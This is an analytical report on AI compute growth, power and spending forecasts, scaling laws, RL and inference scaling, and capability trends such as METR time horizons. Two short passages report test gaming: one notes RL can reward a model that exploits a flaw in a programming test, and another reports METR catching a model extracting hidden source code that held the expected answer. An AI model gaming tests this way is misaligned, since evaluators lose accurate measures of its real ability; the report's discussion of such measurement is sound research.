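Forecasts for the United States vary just as widely. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimate that AI capacity in the country could grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Dean expected the country to reach 50 GW by the end of 2027. The highest of three scenarios in *The AI Power Surge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, would add 83.7 GW to the American grid by 2030.

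The largest single sites are on trend so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system would grow from 300 MW in March 2025 to 9 GW in June 2030, when it would have 2 million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion. It considered the chips and money achievable but doubted that one system could get 9 GW of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Growth at a constant rate between those dates would reach about 2.3 GW in May 2028, almost exactly what Microsoft plans for Fairwater. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) projected less for 2028, with training needing up to 1 GW at one site, but a similar 8 GW for 2030.

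Energy problems have stopped individual projects. OpenAI paused one in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It also dropped a site in Norway and decided against expanding its data centre in Texas. Yet the company says it met its target of 10 GW in the United States several years before the 2029 deadline. That figure includes capacity it has only contracted for, 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days, which suppliers still have to deliver. So far, electricity shortages have moved and delayed projects more than they have reduced the total.

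### Money and demand

The four largest cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had forecast capital spending of about $600 billion for 2026 when Patel gave his interview in March. Some of that pays for land, buildings and power equipment for later sites rather than chips that will run this year. Dean had expected worldwide spending on AI data centres to be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. If Epoch AI is right that spending will approach $1 trillion in 2026, it is running about a year ahead of Dean's forecast.

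Current profits can't sustain this for long. According to Epoch AI, capital spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Any further increase has to come from higher profits, borrowing or outside investors. OpenAI already depends on investors. It expects to spend about $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in Financial Express' *AI and 2030*.

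CSIS thought American capital markets could manage the financing, but its most expensive scenario cost $2.35 trillion in total by 2030. At $1 trillion a year, the world would spend that in less than two and a half years. The comparison is rough because the CSIS scenarios cover generative AI in the United States, but CSIS was clearly assessing a smaller build-out than the one now under way.

Demand gives investors a reason to keep investing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% during the year, and Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so these increases are strong evidence of a shortage, and supply is currently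 limiting growth more than demand is.

The shortage also makes chips and memory more expensive, so the same budget buys less compute. $45 billion is less than a twentieth of what the industry will spend on AI infrastructure in the year. Investors are paying for revenue they expect several years from now, so a disappointing year could cut spending long before factories or power grids reach their limits. Money therefore looks like the constraint most likely to cause a sudden slowdown, while shortages of chips and power would tend to cause a gradual one.

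### The range for 2028 and 2030

The AI Futures Project has apparently lowered its own forecast. A preview version of the Europe 2031 page gave the group's latest estimate as 300 GW worldwide by 2030, but this figure is second-hand and the public version omits it. The public version cites the group's 2025 estimate of 435 GW and notes that the group's forthcoming work will also forecast slower growth. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation to governments, not a prediction.

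Epoch AI's widely cited *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that manufacturers could probably supply the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for a single training run, even after several developers had divided up the supply and set some aside to serve customers. That would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's later *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

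Two consultancies have published lower global forecasts. Bain's *How can we meet AI's insatiable demand for compute power* (2025) suggests that computing needs could reach 200 GW by 2030, and McKinsey's *Data center demands* projects that AI capacity will grow only 3.5 times.

Forecasts in gigawatts are difficult to compare with forecasts in H100e because estimates of the power needed per H100e range from 230 to 550 watts. At those rates, 300 GW could run from 550 million to 1.3 billion H100e. The starting point is also uncertain. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, while Europe 2031 puts the capacity of AI data centres at the same date at about 30 GW.

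The table below extends Dean's forecast beyond 2027 by assuming that chip production grows by a factor of 1.25 a year, the slower rate he expected, and efficiency by his usual factor of 1.35. Rows marked "calculated" use the arithmetic given earlier. A dash means the source gives no figure for that year.

| Forecast | What it measures | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5 times a year (calculated) | World stock | 342 million H100e | 2,150 million H100e |
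| The same until 2028, then flat spending (calculated) | World stock | 342 million H100e | about 1,000 million H100e |
| Dean, extended (calculated) | World stock | about 200 million H100e | about 660 million H100e |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 estimate, cited by Europe 2031 | World stock | – | 435 GW |
| AI Futures Project, newer estimate, reported by Europe 2031 | World stock | – | 300 GW |
| Bain | World computing needs | – | 200 GW |
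| McKinsey | World AI capacity | – | 3.5 times the starting level |
| IEA | Electricity used by AI data centres | – | 3 times the starting level |
| Enverus | AI chips produced in the year | – | 25 GW (18 to 35) |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, reported by Modern Power Systems | AI capacity in the United States | – | over 50 GW |
| Nesov, with flat spending after 2028 (2030 calculated) | Largest training system | 15 million H100e | about 29 million H100e |
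| Epoch AI, older study | Chips available for training | – | 100 million H100e (20 to 400 million) |
| Epoch AI, later study | Largest training run | – | 4 to 16 GW |
| RAND | Training at a single site | up to 1 GW | 8 GW |
| Epoch AI for 2028, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* for 2030 | Largest single site | 2.3 GW (planned) | 9 GW |

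## What scaling laws promise and what they leave out

Scaling laws are the main attempt to connect the number of chips with how good the models trained on them will be. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls predictably as its size, training data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

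### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
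- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A and α set how much loss comes from the model being too small.
- B and β set how much comes from training on too little text.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text, and the best split gives the lowest L. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla clearly did better on a large range of tests.

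The Chinchilla paper's advice was right, but its published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper made the error worse. The old constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The table below shows the losses calculated from each set of constants, using the best split of compute for each.

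| | Original (unrounded) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss at 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.838 | 1.912 |
| Predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.795 | 1.880 |

### What ten times the compute buys

With the corrected constants, the best model for 10²⁵ FLOP has about 312 billion parameters and trains on 5.3 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0485 + 0.0461 = 1.912. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model has about 1 trillion parameters and trains on 16.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0321 + 0.0306 = 1.880.

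Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.032, or less than 2%. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.8% to 15.3%. These numbers are rough, because 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 170 times the compute used for Chinchilla, and most of the models used to fit the formula were far smaller than Chinchilla.

Toby Ord thinks this is a bad return. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. The number follows from an exponent he uses in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, where accuracy (the inverse of loss) grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Doubling accuracy, which halves the loss, therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The Chinchilla formula gives a different figure because it separates out E, the part of the loss that no amount of compute can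 remove. The rest shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

Small changes in loss also add up over long texts. A drop of 0.032 per token makes a typical 100-token passage about 24 times more probable under the larger model. But the formula doesn't predict whether this improvement lets the model do anything new.

### From loss to ability

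In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities can't be predicted from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tests, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted such results with continuous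 measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps could exist. The 2025 paper used continuous measures on small models and still found abrupt changes.

Both groups' evidence is valid because they measured different things. Schaeffer's group showed that a jump in a test score doesn't prove that the model itself changed abruptly. Wei's group described what users see, and users usually need the whole answer to be right. For example, one wrong line may make a program useless.

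The smooth curves help predict dangers only if testers know what to measure and how high it has to get before the ability becomes useful, and they can't learn either from loss alone. They can, however, look for weak forms of an ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem, since an ability that looks absent in a quick test may already be there. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model succeeded on a task called BoxNet in only 3.8% of single attempts, but it solved 34% of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each.

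### How practice moved on

Developers have mostly stopped using the 2020 and 2022 laws to decide how large a model should be. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla fitting method as still widely used, but the split it recommends between model size and training text minimises only the cost of training. A company that serves millions of customers also pays every time the model runs. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that developers responded by training smaller models on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this deliberate overtraining.

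The formula shows why this is attractive. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could train a model a quarter of the optimal size on four times as much text. Its loss would be only 0.012 higher than the optimal model's, matching that of an optimal model trained with about half the compute. Generating each token would take roughly a quarter as much compute. For a widely used model, that saving can easily exceed the compute wasted in training.

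The other big change is that developers no longer scale only pretraining. They also use large amounts of compute for RL, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover, and for inference.

### When the text runs out

The formula assumes that every token is new to the model, which can't stay true forever. A commenter on a forum copy of Ord's essay *How well does RL scale?* gave a rough estimate, with no derivation, that puts the limit for natural text at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Under the corrected formula, those budgets correspond to about 50 trillion and 155 trillion tokens.

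If the compute of the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of xAI's Grok 4, it would pass 10²⁸ FLOP in less than two years. The supply of training text could last longer than that because much of the new compute goes into reinforcement learning, or run out sooner because overtrained models use more text for the same compute.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. A repeated token is presumably worth less than a new one but more than nothing. For the worst case, suppose that repeats add nothing and the supply ends at 155 trillion tokens. A developer who goes from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP can still train a model ten times larger on the same text, and by the formula the loss falls 84% as much as it would with unlimited text. For the next tenfold increase, the figure is 57%, but this is doubtful because the model would have about 0.14 tokens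 per parameter and the formula fits badly below 0.4. These models would also cost ten and then a hundred times as much to run. Running out of text would therefore probably hurt developers through higher running costs before it stopped the loss from falling.

The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on text quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others which found that the number is lower when the text is better.

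Synthetic data, which models generate, could extend the supply of training data. A developer has a strong model produce many answers, keeps the good ones and trains another model on them, which turns inference compute into training data. Like repeated attempts at a problem, this works best where a program can check the answers. Otherwise the developer may train the new model on the old one's mistakes.

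Synthetic data can also make a model worse at subjects the data doesn't cover. Cheng and colleagues took correct mathematics solutions written by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model and trained two smaller models on 40,000 of them. One, Google's Gemma 3, got worse in every area they tested outside mathematics. The other, a Qwen model, got worse in many areas but improved in some, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its similarity to the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment was small and covered only one subject, so it doesn't show what a large and varied synthetic dataset would do.

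RL needs less new material, because the model makes fresh attempts at the same problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. The models' scores on 1,000 problems held back from training kept improving.

### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

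In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated that increasing RL compute 100-fold brings the same improvement as increasing inference compute tenfold. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, as compute rises by a factor of about 100. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

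The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. Ord checked this against a later chart for OpenAI's o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had roughly ten times as much RL training. This fits his ratio because three is about the square root of ten.

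RL looks even worse in comparison with pretraining. Each jump between successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites estimates that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold to match such a jump. On those estimates, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold, because it needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it started so small. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, as xAI indicated for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump after GPT-5 that would need little extra compute, with most later gains depending on longer reasoning. Customers would pay for those gains every time they used the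 model.

### Objections to Ord

The ratio rests on little data. Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the slopes are based on a handful of points. Better methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that in the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common alternative, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the budget.

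To explain why RL would scale badly, Ord had pointed out that it gives a model far less information per operation than pretraining. A commenter called Jacob objected that a constant disadvantage would only shift the line on a logarithmic chart, not make it less steep. The line becomes less steep only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Longer reasoning could have this effect. Ord noted that as DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the length of the model's attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Ord agreed that this could explain part of the gap. Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, compared with Ord's factor of three. On that guess, matching 100 times more pretraining would take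 between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, rather than a million. Which estimate is right matters a great deal for planning, but the public data can't settle it.

Other critics accept the ratio but think it doesn't reflect the purpose of RL. One argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, so it can enable a model to do tasks that the old model could never do, however long it reasoned. Ord agreed but replied that developers then have to pay for both the RL and the longer reasoning.

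Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether longer reasoning makes models more expensive relative to people. A task that takes a person twice as long should take a model about twice as many tokens. If so, the model's cost rises but stays the same share of what a person would charge. The author suspects that most progress in 2025 followed this pattern, but illustrates the argument with invented data. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks had doubled faster than the models' time horizons.

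### Does inference stay expensive?

Epoch AI also argues in its reply that high inference costs don't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three in eight months, or about five times a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them and can be less reliable on other tasks.

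Falling costs help with older abilities, but Ord's concern is who pays for the newest ones. He argued in the comments that many people pay about $1 a day for AI and that most wouldn't go much above $10. If the next big improvement takes 1,000 times more inference, users could pay ten times more, but efficiency would still have to improve a hundredfold. That takes four years at the rate Ord assumed, about 3.2 times a year, and two to three at Epoch AI's rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's also counts gains from models that need fewer tokens, but both suggest that inference scaling would slow down for ordinary users rather than stop. Businesses could adopt the improvement sooner where a better answer is worth much more to them, as it may be in programming.

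### Why RL runs level off

The study by Khatri and colleagues is stronger evidence on RL than OpenAI's charts, because they controlled what changed between runs. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and described each run with this curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply R rises. A and B are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the Chinchilla formula.

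If B is 1, a run at C_mid has made 50% of the possible gain. Ten times as much compute takes it to 91%, and 100 times as much takes it to 99%. Ord assumed his straight lines were the middle of such an S-shaped curve. If so, his ratio can't be constant, because the value of more RL depends on how close a run already is to its ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extended it to 100,000 hours, and the actual scores followed it closely. They also found that different methods have different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer by itself raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

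The ceiling applies to a fixed model, training set and method, so reaching it is a reason to change one of them, not a sign that RL has stopped working. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added this study, reports that a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. Pretraining a larger model and doing more RL can therefore complement each other.

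### Generality and goals

Each of these laws predicts performance on data similar to the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on the same kind of text that their models were trained on. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to performance on problems held out from the training collection, though scores on a separate mathematics test also rose. Neither result shows how much a model trained on mathematics will improve at law or planning.

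Cheng and colleagues tested this directly by using reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different approaches across 16 attempts at a question, down from 3.24. In mathematics especially, the trained models were often more likely to succeed on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when they had 1,024 attempts at each.

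After RL, about 13% of the Qwen model's answers used a method that was missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those methods may have been rare rather than new, since 16 attempts is a small sample. On BoxNet, where the original model had rarely succeeded, training improved both its single-attempt score and the share of problems it solved in 1,024 attempts. More RL can therefore broaden or narrow what a model can do, depending on the model and the task, and we can't tell from a rising score in one subject which is happening in others.

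The laws also have no term for a model's goals. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, whether the text is honest or deceptive. In reinforcement learning, a model that passes a programming test by exploiting a flaw in the test scores as well as one that writes correct code. A developer could therefore predict a training run's score accurately without knowing whether the model would write correct code or exploit the test.

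## How far added compute explains the gains in capability so far

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, or its score on one kind of problem. Strong models soon reach the top of most tests, so researchers need a scale that doesn't depend on any single test to compare models over several years. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

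### The record since GPT-4

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

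The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every four months at 14 points a year.

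A separate Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The first reasoning model came out five months later, so either something else started the acceleration or the estimated date is slightly off, which could well be the case because the early scores are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but in October 2024, which better fits reasoning models as the cause.

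A single index does not show differences between subjects. Astra has the highest overall score and the record in mathematics, but Epoch AI gives it 164 points in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. The progress in mathematics is also visible outside benchmarks. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

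### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizons cover a narrower range of work, mostly software, but are easier to picture. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Even people who follow this trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the best horizon at year's end would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within a month. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

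She didn't take the 12 hours literally, though, because the 95% range runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. The suite also included few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Lee therefore thought that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

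Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such attempts, so METR now has to decide what counts as a solution before it can measure ability.

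METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

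METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

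### What compute buys when the method stays the same

None of these trends shows what caused the gains. One way to isolate the effect of compute is to compare models of different sizes that a developer trained by the same method on roughly the same text. Training compute is then proportional to the number of parameters. Three model families in Epoch AI's data come close to meeting these conditions.

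| Family | Sizes compared (billion parameters) | ECI | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 7 and 70 | 98.4 and 113.6 | 15 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) | 3 and 32 | 107.2 and 119.2 | 12 points |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 and 70 | 115.4 and 125.5 | 11 points |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 70 and 405 | 125.5 and 129.0 | 5 points |

The training compute of leading models has grown fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase adds 5 to 15 points, compute alone would add roughly 3 to 11 points a year. That could explain from under half to all of the progress before reasoning models appeared, but only about a quarter to three quarters of the 14 points a year gained since.

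These numbers are rough, because the scores of the two largest Llama 3.1 models have overlapping error ranges and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored slightly below the 13-billion one. The low end may be closer to the truth for today's leading models, since the gains shrank as the models grew. But the comparison understates what compute can do, because a developer with ten times the compute would normally use more text as well as a larger model.

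Estimates of algorithmic progress offer another way to gauge compute's contribution. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues found rates of progress somewhat higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. The earlier work found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At those rates, algorithms multiplied effective compute by 1.8 to 5.3 a year, while physical compute multiplied it by five. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute would account for between half and three quarters of the growth in effective compute, or somewhat less at the newer, higher rates.

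### Gains without a larger training run

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the best-known test of making a model larger without adding reasoning. It was the company's largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it scored 137.6, five points below o1, which was two months older. GPT-5 later scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute.

R1 and V3, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, allow a cleaner comparison because both were built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek released them less than a month apart, and R1 scored 139.7 to V3's 133.1. The difference came from RL and the longer reasoning it produced. Both use compute, but neither required a larger pretraining run.

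*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without written reasoning. On 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 and similar models succeed half the time at questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's time horizons, measured with reasoning and tools allowed, have recently doubled about three times a year. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the recent gain in horizons comes from letting models think and act for longer, and less from improvements in what they can do without written reasoning.

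Better methods can also save a great deal of compute. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is nearly sixfold a year. Large models may gain less, because a method that helps a small model can fail on a large one.

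### Why the trends don't separate the causes

Compute, algorithms and training data all improved every year, and newer models usually benefited from all three, so the trend in capability over time can't show how much each contributed. Comparing models of similar size doesn't separate their contributions either. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 122.4 in June 2024, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 142.4 in April 2026. Better algorithms could explain this gain of about 11 points a year, but Google could also have used more compute on the newer model by training it on more text, doing more RL or having it learn from a larger model's answers.

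Added compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, because researchers need it to test new methods at scale. Without the compute it uses for experiments, OpenAI would presumably have found fewer algorithmic improvements.

AI agents have made the causes of capability gains even harder to separate, because they use inference compute to do research. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

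METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace of progress without faster growth in training compute. This rules out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not other uses of compute. Training compute could also still contribute a lot at the new pace. Suppose it provided half of the earlier progress and kept adding the same number of points each year. After the pace doubled, it would provide a quarter of the progress. It would have caused none of the acceleration, but progress would still slow by a quarter without it.

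The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other choices in the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Infobae adds that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that explanations such as hiring or new data might account for the start of the acceleration but not for why it has lasted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to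 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Experiments with AI agents working alone suggest a smaller effect. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of time for each 1% speedup, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. These results are consistent with the Anthropic report, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant.

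Growing compute probably accounts for a large part of the gains, perhaps about half, and few of the new methods would have worked as well without it. But the acceleration since 2024 needed a change of method, from scaling up pretraining to teaching models to reason. "Scaling alone" is therefore a poor description of how companies built their recent models. Gwern's weak version of the scaling hypothesis, in which compute is necessary but researchers still have to invent the components, fits this record better than the strong version.

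### The sceptics' arguments

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at any scale. He argues that predicting text doesn't teach a model how the physical world works or how to plan. He has also argued that errors accumulate, so the chance of success falls exponentially with a task's length, as in Ord's simple model.

The record is evidence against the second argument as a practical limit. If the chance of failure is constant over a task, a model with a 4-minute horizon has a 16% chance of failing for each minute of human work, and a model with a 12-hour horizon has about a 0.1% chance. Errors still accumulate, but models now make far fewer, and reasoning models can notice and correct some of their own. His first argument is harder to judge from this record because METR's software tasks hardly involve the physical world.

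Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in late 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research, in which new ideas matter more than scaling up known methods. He also thinks models generalise much worse than people do. GPT-4.5's disappointing score supports his argument as it applies to pretraining. But the ECI has risen steadily since then, which suggests that the newer approach of adding RL and long reasoning still produces gains.

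Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, says that AI agents still lack abilities a human employee has, especially the ability to keep learning on the job. Time horizons barely test this, because the model starts each task afresh. Those who expect scale to be enough can answer that a model with a long enough record of its earlier work may not need to learn the way people do. That may be true for a week-long project, but it's less convincing for a job where much of the skill comes from years of practice that nobody wrote down.

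In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the premise is flawed. He objects to the 50% threshold and to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. He also mocks a social media prediction from spring 2025 that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take over an hour.

OpenAI's figures for its own research allow a rough check of Marcus's prediction. In March 2026, close to the deadline, its agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that take four to eight, so he was probably right about the date. But by October the figures had risen to 46% and 35%, so the technology still seemed to be improving.

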